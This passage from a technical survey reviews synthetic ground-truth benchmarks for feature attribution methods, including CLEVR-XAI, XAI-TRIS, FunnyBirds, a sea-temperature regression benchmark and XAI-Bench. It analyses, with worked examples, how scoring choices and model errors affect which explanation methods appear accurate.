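The score assumes that the evidence for a class lies in pictures of that class, which is sometimes false. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM highlighted the head of an iguana as evidence for "peacock". The iguana has a round patch on its jowl that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, so the network had probably learned to look for such spots. The heatmap may have been faithful to the network, but it lowered the score. A low score can therefore be caused by either the model or the explanation method. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to find biases in models.

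The Focus score also counts only positive attributions, so it can give a low score to a method whose net attributions are correct. Suppose a method assigns +150 and −50 to the cat pictures, and +150 and −150 to the others. The net attribution is 100 for the cats and zero for the rest, which is perfect if the attributions are meant to add up to the prediction. But the Focus score is 150/300 = 0.5, the same as for a random heatmap. This most affects methods that produce noisy maps with many positive and negative pixels, such as integrated gradients. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the mosaics to count negative attribution on pictures of other classes as correct, but only the original score is available for methods that return no negative values.

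*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests heatmaps on a network that answers questions about images. Each image is a computer rendering of 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. The network receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 possible answers. The correct heatmap for this question covers the sphere. A question about a different object in the same image has a different correct heatmap, so a method that merely highlights conspicuous objects would fail.

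The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex. It scores a heatmap in two ways. *Mass accuracy* is the share of the total attribution that falls on the correct object. *Rank accuracy* is the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that fall on the object, where *K* is the number of pixels the object covers. If the sphere covers 500 pixels and 400 of the 500 highest-scoring pixels fall on it, the rank accuracy is 0.8.

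For complex questions, it is again unclear which objects the heatmap should cover. To answer "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", a network has to find the cube and then count other objects. Arras and colleagues supply several masks for each such question, ranging in this case from the cube alone to every object in the scene. They also convert each heatmap to positive values before scoring it, so the scores don't depend on whether a method got the sign right. They tried ten conversions and reported the best result for each method, which makes the scores somewhat generous.

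### Making the planted feature the only clue

A planted feature cannot serve as ground truth if the model can predict the class without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds. Its designers had matched each animal with its own background and claimed that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. But a network trained on these images could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

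They make a similar objection to a variant of BAM in which the dog appears in only some of the scene classes and so becomes a clue to the scene. A classifier could ignore the dog because the background already identifies the scene. Yang and Kim's accuracy figures partly answer this objection. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog reduced accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. The network therefore relied partly on the dog, but nobody had fixed in advance how much it should.

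Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by destroying the other clues. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and replace each label with the result of a coin flip. The bird now carries no information about the label.
2. Alter part of every image whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours.
3. Train a network. Without using the alteration, its expected accuracy is 50%, so a network that reaches 95% must be using it.

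The correct heatmap therefore lies almost entirely inside the altered region. This also holds for images without the watermark, since its absence is what identifies the negative class. The score is the share of absolute attribution inside the region:

$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the region.

Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks the score should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. Methods were often better at detecting that a watermark was present than that it was absent. They found subtle alterations no more easily than obvious ones, although people most need help with subtle ones.

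They repeated the experiment with beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Networks learned this rule with over 97% accuracy. People often treat a network's *attention* weights, which control how much each word counts in its internal summary of a sentence, as a measure of importance. The articles carried all of the information about the label, but in the first network tested they received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select a few words and then classify using only those did much better, but some also selected decoy articles unrelated to the label.

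This is strong evidence about location because the reasoning does not depend on what people find plausible. It also comes close to defining an amount. Suppose that each label stays the same with probability $r$, where $r$ is at least 0.5, so that the bird is informative as well. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the classifier's accuracy between bird and alteration. Guessing gives 0.5, the alteration alone gives 1, and both together give 1. If the bird alone gives an accuracy of $a$, the alteration's share of the gain is

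$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - a.$$

Since $a$ cannot exceed $r$, the share is at least $1.5 - r$, so the alteration should receive at least 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's scores fell as expected when $r$ rose in the watermark experiments, but not with the other alterations. Even here, the ground truth is a range rather than a single number, and it describes accuracy over a whole dataset, while an attribution method explains a single prediction.

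### Shapes on noisy and crowded backgrounds

Another way to remove competing clues is to draw the background from the same source for every class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in size, colour, rotation and position, and some are very small, which makes the task hard for methods that produce coarse heatmaps. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have been using the shapes, but not necessarily all of each shape. A corner may be enough to recognise a triangle, but the ground truth includes the whole figure. The dataset is mainly used to check the tests that judge heatmaps on real images by masking pixels.

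Clark and colleagues used synthetic backgrounds for XAI-TRIS, which asks a network to distinguish between T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in images of 64 by 64 pixels. There are four tasks:

- **Linear.** A T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- **Multiplicative.** The shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background noise instead of being added to it.
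- **Translations and rotations.** The shape can be anywhere and at any right-angled rotation.
- **XOR.** Both shapes are in every image, each either added to or subtracted from the background. The class depends on whether the two signs match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds (independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs), which makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, using the linear model only on the linear task. Average accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%. They then compared 16 attribution methods with four controls that don't use the model: two edge detectors, random scores, and the image itself as a heatmap. One metric is the share of attribution that falls on the correct pixels, and another is how far the attribution would have to be moved to match the shape.

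Popular methods often did no significantly better than random scores or edge detectors. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly every method in the XOR task and the task with moving shapes. No method was best overall. Explanation quality also varied between networks that solved the same task about equally well, so a user who chose a network for its accuracy could get much worse explanations without noticing. PatternNet, a method designed partly to ignore suppressor variables, did well on the linear and XOR tasks but worse when the shapes moved.

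An edge detector can't explain a model because it doesn't use the model. It probably scored well because smoothed noise has few sharp edges, while the shapes have many. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the moving shapes were unusually conspicuous, since the shapes had to be strengthened until the networks reached 80% accuracy. A high location score is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the method also beats controls like the edge detector. The earlier benchmarks vary in this respect. A random heatmap is easy to beat, whereas CLEVR-XAI's changing questions rule out any method that depends on the image alone.

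Some of the failures may also come from how the correct answer is defined. Smoothing turns background pixels near a shape into suppressor variables, and any attribution to them counts as an error, even though it may describe the network faithfully.

The XOR task has the same structure as a product of two coin flips, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between the T and the L. Under its share metric, XAI-TRIS accepts attribution on either shape in any proportion, which is possible only because the metric checks location.

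### Removing parts and measuring the change

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, goes further by measuring how much each part matters to the trained model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe how it works. The images show cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails, and each of 50 classes is a particular combination of variants. Since a program draws the birds, it can redraw one without its wings and show the background that was behind them. The importance of part $j$ is the resulting change in the model's output:

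$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without the part. On real photographs, removing something leaves a hole unlike anything the network has seen. FunnyBirds avoids this by including birds with missing parts in the training data.

This is model-level ground truth, and it remains valid if the model is inaccurate or relies on the wrong parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data:

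- **Binary images.** They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. Some classes differed only in colour, which left 47.
- **Time series.** They traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance from its centre at up to 1,251 points. Removing a wing changes the corresponding stretch of the series.
- **Tables.** They generated about 4 million rows with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Importance is the change in output when a feature drops by one step.

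The models differed widely in quality, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.89 for images, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables.

They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the results, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a baseline. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and LORE derives scores from a simple rule-based model fitted near the input. *Similarity* is the overlap between the method's scores and the ground truth, with both treated as distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. *AUC* measures how well the method separates important places from randomly chosen ones, and random scores get 0.5.

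| Method | Images: similarity | Images: AUC | Time series: similarity | Time series: AUC | Tables: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.71 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
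| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.39 | 0.49 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.42 | 0.49 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.78 |

On images, LIME was the best method by AUC and the worst by similarity. It first divides the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but it then distributes the importance poorly among the parts. A method can therefore find the right place and still get the amounts wrong. However, the methods differed only slightly in similarity, and the scores varied so much from image to image (the standard deviation for the gradient was 0.43) that the similarity ranking means little.

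The tabular results mostly reflect how importance was defined, even though they look clearer. The ground truth is the change that results from lowering a feature by 0.01, which is almost the same as the derivative, so the gradient's score of 0.98 is unsurprising. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP measured a different quantity, the contribution of each feature relative to a baseline of zero.

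The difference can be large. The labels come from the sum

$$s = 0.5\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}x_1\Big) + 0.25\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}x_2\Big) + 0.125\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}x_3\Big).$$

At $x = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ the three terms are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.09, so $x_1$ contributes 65% of the total. But the sine curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, so a one-step decrease in $x_1$ changes $s$ by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for $x_2$ and 0.0014 for $x_3$. By this definition $x_1$ has about 1% of the importance, and a method that returned the exact contributions to $s$ would score a similarity of only 0.36.

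The sum $s$ is continuous and could have served as a regression target, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use it for classification, training the network to predict whether $s$ is larger than 0.6. Rows with sums of 0.61 and 0.87 therefore have the same label, and the output to be explained is the probability of a class rather than the sum.

Removing whole parts, as in the bird images, is closer to measuring a contribution, but like occlusion it counts interactions more than once. For example, if the function is $x_1x_2 + x_3$, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of zero, removing any one feature reduces the output from 2 to 1, so all three appear equally important. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They are correct by their own definition, but their similarity to the removal scores is only 0.83 when both sets are scaled to add up to 1. The bird images are likely to produce such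 interactions because the class depends on a combination of parts.

### From a class to a number

Most of these benchmarks can show that a method highlights the wrong place. This is valuable because a method that misses the only informative feature in an image should not be trusted with harder cases. Few check whether the scores have the right sign. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth to evaluate image models* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) mentions one exception, a task by Mamalakis and colleagues in which the class depends on whether circles or squares cover more of the image, so a method should give the two shapes opposite signs. None of these designs tests whether the scores are right in the unit of the prediction, and a class often has no such unit that anyone cares about.

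Planting an object does not supply the amounts that regression needs. A watermark works as a planted answer in classification because its presence or absence determines the class, but that is not enough to determine a continuous target, which can take any value in a range. The designer would have to vary some property of the mark, such as its brightness, and choose a function that converts that property into the target.

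One could adapt the coin-flip procedure to regression by replacing the target with random numbers and adding a patch to each image whose brightness encodes its number. An accurate model would have to read the patch, so all of the attribution should fall there. Conservation would also fix the total attribution, once the baseline was defined as either a dark patch or no patch. But with only one informative feature, the benchmark couldn't test how a method splits a prediction of 15.4°C among regions of a map. That test requires several features that contribute different known amounts.

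Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover came closest to this with images. They drew up to two circles, two squares and two crosses in each picture and computed the target from the counts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$y = 0.55\,g_1 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.18\,g_3.$$

A second version applies a sine to each count, and a second dataset uses circles of three brightness levels instead of three shapes. Convolutional networks learned to predict $y$ from 50,000 images, and the weights 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 served as the ground truth for the corresponding objects.

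They checked the ground truth against a modified version of LIME that tries every combination of objects, but did not use the benchmark to compare methods. For the regression networks, the distance between the ground truth and LIME's answers was between 0.07 and 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. The close match is encouraging, but the check assumes that LIME is right, which is what a benchmark should help to establish.

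In some images, the weights also differ from the contributions. In the sine version, an image with one of two possible circles has $g_1 = 0.5$, so the circle contributes $0.55\sin(\pi/4) = 0.39$. Two circles together contribute 0.55, or 0.275 each if they share the credit equally. The ground truth assigns circles a weight of 0.55 in both images. The comparison also treats each heatmap as a probability distribution, which removes the sign and the unit, so a heatmap could show every amount at ten times its true size and still get a perfect score.

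## A regression benchmark built from additive functions

Mamalakis and colleagues built a regression benchmark in which several hundred features each contribute a different known amount. The inputs are artificial maps of sea surface temperature, and the output represents the climate of one region, such as its rainfall. They wrote the function that computes the output from each map, so they can calculate the correct contribution of every patch of sea on every map.

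### One curve for each patch of sea

The function is additively separable, with one term for each of the 458 cells on the map:

$$F(X) = C_1(X_1) + C_2(X_2) + \dots + C_{458}(X_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

Each $C_i$ is a curve that converts $x_i$, the temperature of cell $i$, into an amount added to the output. That amount doesn't depend on the other cells, so with a baseline of zero, cell $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$, however complicated the curve.

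Zero also has a physical meaning here. The maps show anomalies, which are departures from the usual temperature for the season, so a map of zeros represents a sea at its usual temperature. The condition $C_i(0)=0$ means that such a sea produces the region's usual climate. Zero is therefore a less arbitrary baseline than most, which matters because the same group later showed how much changing the baseline can alter an explanation.

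They made the dataset in three steps:

1. They drew one million maps at random, using the correlations found in monthly observations of the real sea. Neighbouring cells therefore tend to warm and cool together, and so do some distant ones.
2. They gave each cell a curve made of six straight segments that meet at five break points. One break point is always at zero, and the others are at random positions within the cell's range. The slopes are random too, but similar for neighbouring cells.
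3. They added up the 458 terms for each map to get its output.

Straight segments can approximate any curve, so Mamalakis and colleagues did not have to choose a particular kind of nonlinearity. The segments also allow warm and cold anomalies to have effects of different sizes, as they do in the real climate, where El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, do not have exactly opposite effects outside the tropics. The highest tenth of the outputs came from maps that resemble La Niña and the lowest tenth from maps that resemble El Niño, which the researchers take as a sign of realism. However, the slopes are random, so the function does not describe any real region.

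They then trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps and kept 100,000 for testing. On the test maps, its $R^2$, the share of the output's variation that the predictions explain, was slightly above 99%. Linear regression reached only 65%, so a model has to learn the curves' nonlinearity to predict well.

### What the methods scored

For every test map, Mamalakis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the 458 scores in a method's heatmap and the 458 true contributions. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team also describes two maps in detail, with outputs of 0.066 and −0.147.

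| Method | Map with output 0.066 | Map with output −0.147 | Average over 100,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.08 | 0.03 | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.10 | 0.07 | about 0 |
| Input times gradient | about 0.8 | 0.80–0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.80–0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.82 | 0.80–0.85 | about 0.8 |
| LRP, standard rule | 0.82 | 0.80–0.85 | about 0.8 |

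The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, which can be a very poor substitute for contribution. On the first map, the gradient was negative over the eastern tropical Pacific, where the true contributions were positive. For example, a cell with a slope of −0.2 that is 1.5 units colder than usual contributes about +0.3. Anomalies are negative about as often as they are positive, so the slope and the contribution have opposite signs about half the time, and their correlation averages near zero.

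The four successful methods are less independent than they appear in the table. Ancona and colleagues proved that on a ReLU network such as this one, the standard LRP rule gives exactly the same result as input times gradient. All four methods multiply the input by some version of the gradient, so they could share errors.

### A rule that mixes up the signs

LRP comes in several versions. The one that Mamalakis and colleagues warn about uses only positive signals when it passes a neuron's score down to the layer below:

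$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\,R_j^{(l+1)}.$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ equals the signal $z_{ij}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive signals that reach neuron $j$. This is the $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ rule. The fraction is never negative, so every score has the same sign as the prediction. If the network predicts more rain than usual, the heatmap can't show any patch of sea that reduced the rain.

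On the first map, the rule highlighted the entire Atlantic as a positive contributor, although the Atlantic had lowered the output. The limitation would be tolerable if the rule simply left such features out.

A small network shows how this can happen. Suppose the network computes $x_1 - x_2$ in a roundabout way, with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

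For $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 3$, the hidden units are 8 and 3 and the output is 2. The true contributions are 5 and −3. The positive-only rule passes the whole output of 2 to $h_1$, because the signal from $h_2$ is negative. It then divides the 2 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 5 to 3, giving them 1.25 and 0.75, so $x_2$ appears to have raised the output although it lowered it by 3. The standard rule passes 8 to $h_1$ and −6 to $h_2$, which gives the correct contributions of 5 and −3.

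If the model computes $x_1 - x_2$ directly, without hidden units, the positive-only rule returns 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so it leaves $x_2$ out but doesn't give it the wrong sign. Mamalakis and colleagues saw the same thing when they applied the rule to a linear model, and they suspect the mixing becomes more likely as models become more complex.

To check that the Atlantic was no exception, they compared the rule's heatmaps with two altered versions of the truth, one with negative contributions set to zero and one with the signs ignored. The heatmaps matched the version without signs better, so the rule finds cells that matter but doesn't show whether they raise or lower the prediction. Even against that version, it scored below the standard rule, with 0.58 on the first map. A related method, Deep Taylor decomposition, gives similar heatmaps and is undefined for negative predictions,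 so it can't be used for many regression problems.

### Why the best methods stop at 0.8

Occlusion and integrated gradients are among the four best methods, which score about 0.8. Applied to the function $F$ itself, with a baseline of zero, both would score 1, because they return exactly $C_i(x_i)$ for every cell. Their whole shortfall must therefore come from differences between the network and $F$, so 0.8 does not measure the accuracy of these two methods.

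Mamalakis and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they generated a large number of maps, and they say that no method should be expected to reach 1. But they did not measure how much of the 0.2 shortfall is due to the network.

An $R^2$ of 99% seems to leave little room for such a gap, and if the cells varied independently it would leave very little. Correlated cells change this. Suppose two neighbouring cells have a correlation of $\rho$, and the network gives one of them a slope that is too high by $\delta$ and the other a slope that is too low by $\delta$. The prediction is then off by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$, and the contributions are off by $\delta x_1$ and $-\delta x_2$. If each cell has a variance of 1, the average squared errors are

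$$\text{prediction: } 2\delta^2(1-\rho), \qquad \text{contributions, added together: } 2\delta^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, the error in the contributions is 20 times the error in the prediction, so a network can predict almost perfectly while assigning much of the credit to the wrong neighbour.

Another result also suggests that the network is responsible. Mamalakis and colleagues applied input times gradient to the linear regression, and the attributions had an average correlation with the truth of only about 0.55. The method is exact for a linear model with a zero baseline, so the entire shortfall came from the model.

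The other sign is the tie between input times gradient and integrated gradients. Take a curve that rises by 2 per unit up to $x=1$ and by 0.5 per unit after that. At $x=2$ the true contribution is 2.5, which integrated gradients returns, but input times gradient returns $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. If the network had reproduced all the curves exactly, integrated gradients would have scored 1 and input times gradient would have scored less. Both scored about 0.8, so the network's curves probably differed from the true ones by enough to hide the difference between the methods.

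### Networks that learn different functions

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested the effect of correlation directly. They made nine versions of the benchmark, each with 460 cells, by mixing in increasing amounts of a pattern in which all cells rise and fall together. For each version they generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million maps and trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points, for 360 networks in all.

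Stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement between heatmaps and truth, although the researchers expected it to and the calculation with two neighbours suggested it would. With 1,000 maps, the average even rose at first. They suspect that strengthening all the correlations together smoothed out noise and made the function easier to learn.

With 1,000 training maps, some heatmaps matched the truth well and others very badly, and this spread increased sharply from the sixth level of correlation onwards. With one million maps, the spread stayed narrow at every level. Real climate records are much closer in size to the small datasets, since a century of monthly observations supplies only 1,200 maps. A scientist who trains one network on such a record and explains one prediction could easily get a bad heatmap.

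Krell and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to the networks, which learned different functions that predict about equally well, rather than to the attribution methods. As part of their evidence, they changed the values of some cells and checked whether the network's output moved as the heatmap implied. By this measure, the heatmaps described their own networks about as well under strong correlation as under weak correlation.

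They also divided the map into square blocks of cells. Adding up the scores within two-by-two blocks brought the heatmaps much closer to the truth, as one would expect if the networks had mostly moved credit between neighbouring cells. Calculating SHAP values for whole blocks gave almost the same result as adding up the values for single cells. Krell and colleagues take this as a sign that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate. That inference is weaker, because the two calculations must agree on any additive function, and the networks had learned to approximate one. In an earlier study of a network that predicts fog, Krell and other colleagues found that the choice of grouping could change the explanation completely.

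Krell and colleagues' most practical finding is that networks whose heatmaps agreed with each other also tended to have heatmaps that matched the ground truth. Someone without ground truth could therefore train several networks and distrust the explanations on which they differ. Agreement is less conclusive than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Krell and colleagues say the relationship still needs testing with other data and kinds of network.

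LIME did far worse than the other methods. Its agreement with the ground truth was practically zero, so it was left out of the analysis. SHAP did about as well as input times gradient, but it needed 10,000 evaluations of the network per heatmap before its results stopped changing from run to run.

### Interactions and amounts

The additive function leaves out interactions between features, which are where attribution methods disagree most, so the similar scores are little help in choosing a method when features interact. Occlusion benefits most from this omission because it would otherwise count joint effects twice.

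Mamalakis and colleagues concede that the additive form may not represent more complex physical problems. They chose it as the simplest nonlinear form that meets their requirements for a benchmark. In the published version of the paper, they added a warning that the best methods might perform worse if features interact or the network has a different architecture. They also proposed deriving future benchmarks from differential equations. Higgs and colleagues later used the Lorenz-63 equations, which, unlike the additive form, contain products of variables.

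Using correlation as the score is a more avoidable weakness, because correlation ignores size. Suppose three cells contribute 6, 4 and −2, for a total of 8. All three heatmaps in the table would score a perfect 1.

| Heatmap | Sum | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, −2 | 8 | 1 |
| 12, 8, −4 | 16 | 1 |
| 11, 9, 3 | 23 | 1 |

The second heatmap doubles every amount. The third adds 5 to every amount, which turns a negative contribution into a positive one. For someone who wants to know how many millimetres of rain came from the Pacific, both are wrong. Mamalakis and colleagues point to earlier studies that used the same measure, but that does not solve the problem.

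The network's prediction errors also affect the amounts. For the map with an output of 0.0660, the network predicted 0.0802. A method that satisfies conservation distributes the network's prediction, so its scores would add up to about a fifth too much even if their pattern were perfect.

A stricter comparison could use existing data. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) published the maps, outputs and true contributions in *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset*. Anyone can train a model on the maps and outputs and report the average error per cell, in the unit of the output, alongside the correlation.

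### Convolutional networks change the ranking

Mamalakis and colleagues soon found that their ranking of methods did not hold for another kind of network. They trained a convolutional network, the type most often used for images, to decide whether circular or square frames cover more pixels in a 65-by-65-pixel picture. It was right slightly more than 99% of the time.

Each pixel of a square frame counts as +1, each pixel of a circular frame as −1 and each background pixel as 0, so the sum is the difference in area between the square and circular frames. One picture has 270 square pixels and 180 circular ones, so its sum is 90. Mamalakis and colleagues trained the network only on the sign of the sum, which makes this a classification benchmark, but the same pictures could serve for regression if the network had to predict the sum itself.

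The table compares the approximate correlations with the truth in both benchmarks. The correlations for the pictures come from a few examples, but a check across many pictures gave a similar ranking.

| Method | Sea temperature maps | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, standard LRP | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | – | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | no sign | 0.1–0.2 |
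| LRP, composite rule | – | 0.8–0.9 |

The *composite* rule combines the two other LRP rules. It uses the standard rule in the fully connected layers near the output to separate positive from negative contributions, and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers to keep the heatmap smooth. The other methods produced noisier heatmaps. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this partly to *gradient shattering*, in which gradients in deep networks tend to change erratically from one input to the next. The effect was much stronger in a network almost twice as deep, which they trained to count atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations. For that network, the heatmaps from the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients were too noisy to interpret.

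The composite rule's lead may be partly due to the ground truth, which gives every pixel in a frame the same value and so favours smooth heatmaps. If a network identified frames mainly by their corners, even a faithful explanation of it would lose points.

The task is also not really additive in the pixels. Mamalakis and colleagues note that whether a pixel counts as +1 or −1 depends on its neighbours, because a single pixel is neither a circle nor a square. The pixels therefore interact, and their contributions no longer have a unique solution. Some of the drop from 0.8 to between 0.5 and 0.6 may come from these interactions rather than from the type of network.

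Another of their tests applies to any regression model whose inputs have a unit. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to keep its predictions the same, like switching from kelvins to degrees Celsius. The frames now had a value of 0 and the background a value of −1. Input times gradient and most of the LRP rules gave the inside of the frames no credit, because they multiply by the input, which was zero there. Integrated gradients also failed, but only because its baseline was still all zeros. A baseline of −1 would have restored the original result. Deep SHAP was hardly affected, since it takes its comparison values from the training data.

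### From sea temperatures to counted shapes

Choosing a function, generating data and training a network until it matches the function also works for pictures of objects. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) did this in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* with two datasets of counted objects, AIXI-Shape and AIXI-Color. They took the function with sines for these datasets from earlier work by Cortez and Embrechts on tables of random numbers.

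Before explaining a trained network, they applied their modified version of LIME to the function itself, which removes any error due to training. The climate benchmark lacks this check. For the regression tasks, the distance from the ground truth was between 0.04 and 0.06 for the function, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for the networks. So most of the small mismatch was present without a network, and training added the rest. The same check on the climate function would show directly how much of the missing 0.2 comes from the network, at least for methods that need only inputs and outputs.

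LIME's success here is consistent with its failure in the experiments of Krell and colleagues. A picture here contains at most six objects, so the modified version of LIME can try all 64 combinations of present and absent objects. Trying every combination is impossible with the 460 cells in the other experiments, so LIME has to rely on a random sample.

Later that year, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) placed the same shapes on textured backgrounds and compared 13 methods in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*. One dataset has a background of regular lines, another a single wood texture, and the third draws on 5,640 different textures. Methods that pass the output back through the network, such as LRP and integrated gradients, were more accurate than methods that hide parts of the picture and than Grad-CAM and similar methods, but their heatmaps were noisier.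 The comparison treats each heatmap as a probability distribution, so it measures how well the methods divide up the credit but not whether the amounts are right.

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticised this approach for relying on global instead of local importance, because its weights are the same for every picture. The climate benchmark doesn't have this problem, since $C_i(x_i)$ changes with every map.

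The datasets can be repaired for regression without drawing a single new picture, since the objects and the function are known. Take the version with sines and a picture that contains one square and two crosses. Squares have a weight of 0.27 and crosses a weight of 0.18, and the counts are scaled so that two objects of a kind equal 1. Relative to an empty picture, the contributions are

$$\text{square: } 0.27\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{4}\Big) = 0.19, \qquad \text{both crosses: } 0.18\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\Big) = 0.18.$$

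If the two crosses share their credit equally, each contributes 0.09, so the square matters about twice as much as either cross, compared with one and a half times as much under the fixed weights. The recalculated contributions add up to the target of 0.37, so a benchmark that used them could check the amounts as well as the pattern.

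## Tabular generators and hand-built models with numerical outputs

Tables are easier to control than maps or pictures because they usually have few features and each column means something on its own. A researcher can choose how the columns vary, write a formula that turns each row into a number, and train a model on the result. Some groups use classes instead of the number. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has an exact formula for the contributions in its linear task but sorts the rows into three classes, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a threshold to turn their sum into two classes. The benchmarks that keep a numerical output differ mainly in where they get the correct contributions.

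### Exact Shapley values from a known distribution

Conditional Shapley values depend on the model's average prediction when only some of the features are known. In real data this average is largely guesswork. With ten features there are 1,024 possible sets of known features, and for many of them the table has no rows that resemble the case in question. Computing exact Shapley values for real data at scale is also infeasible, so *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a model that learns to predict them, is trained on synthetic tables.

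Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, solve the problem by choosing the distribution themselves. Their software library, XAI-Bench, draws the inputs from a multivariate Gaussian (normal) distribution. In the main experiments every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$. If $K$ is the set of known features and $U$ the set of unknown ones, the unknown features again follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean and covariance

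$$\mu^* = \mu_U + \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K), \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU}.$$

(The paper has a plus sign in the second formula, but it must be a minus, since learning the values of some features can't make the others less certain.) A program can draw any number of samples from this distribution and average the model's predictions, so the Shapley values are exact apart from sampling error.

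The targets are continuous. With five features, the main functions are:

- **Linear.** $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$.
- **Nonlinear additive.** $\sin(x_1) + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$.
- **Piecewise constant.** A sum of steps, such as $+1$ if $x_1$ is at least zero and $-1$ otherwise.

The fifth feature has no effect in any of them. Another version, which is piecewise linear, reverses the order of the weights when the sum of the features is negative.

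The reference values are the Shapley values of the trained model, not of the formula, so the network's errors do not count against the attribution method, whereas they do in the climate benchmark.

However, the reference depends on a disputed question, which is whether a feature that the model ignores should get credit for being correlated with one that it uses. Liu and colleagues implement both the conditional version of Shapley values, which gives such a feature credit, and the interventional version, which does not. They recommend the interventional version for explaining why a model refused a loan and the conditional version for studying the data, but their main score uses the conditional version.

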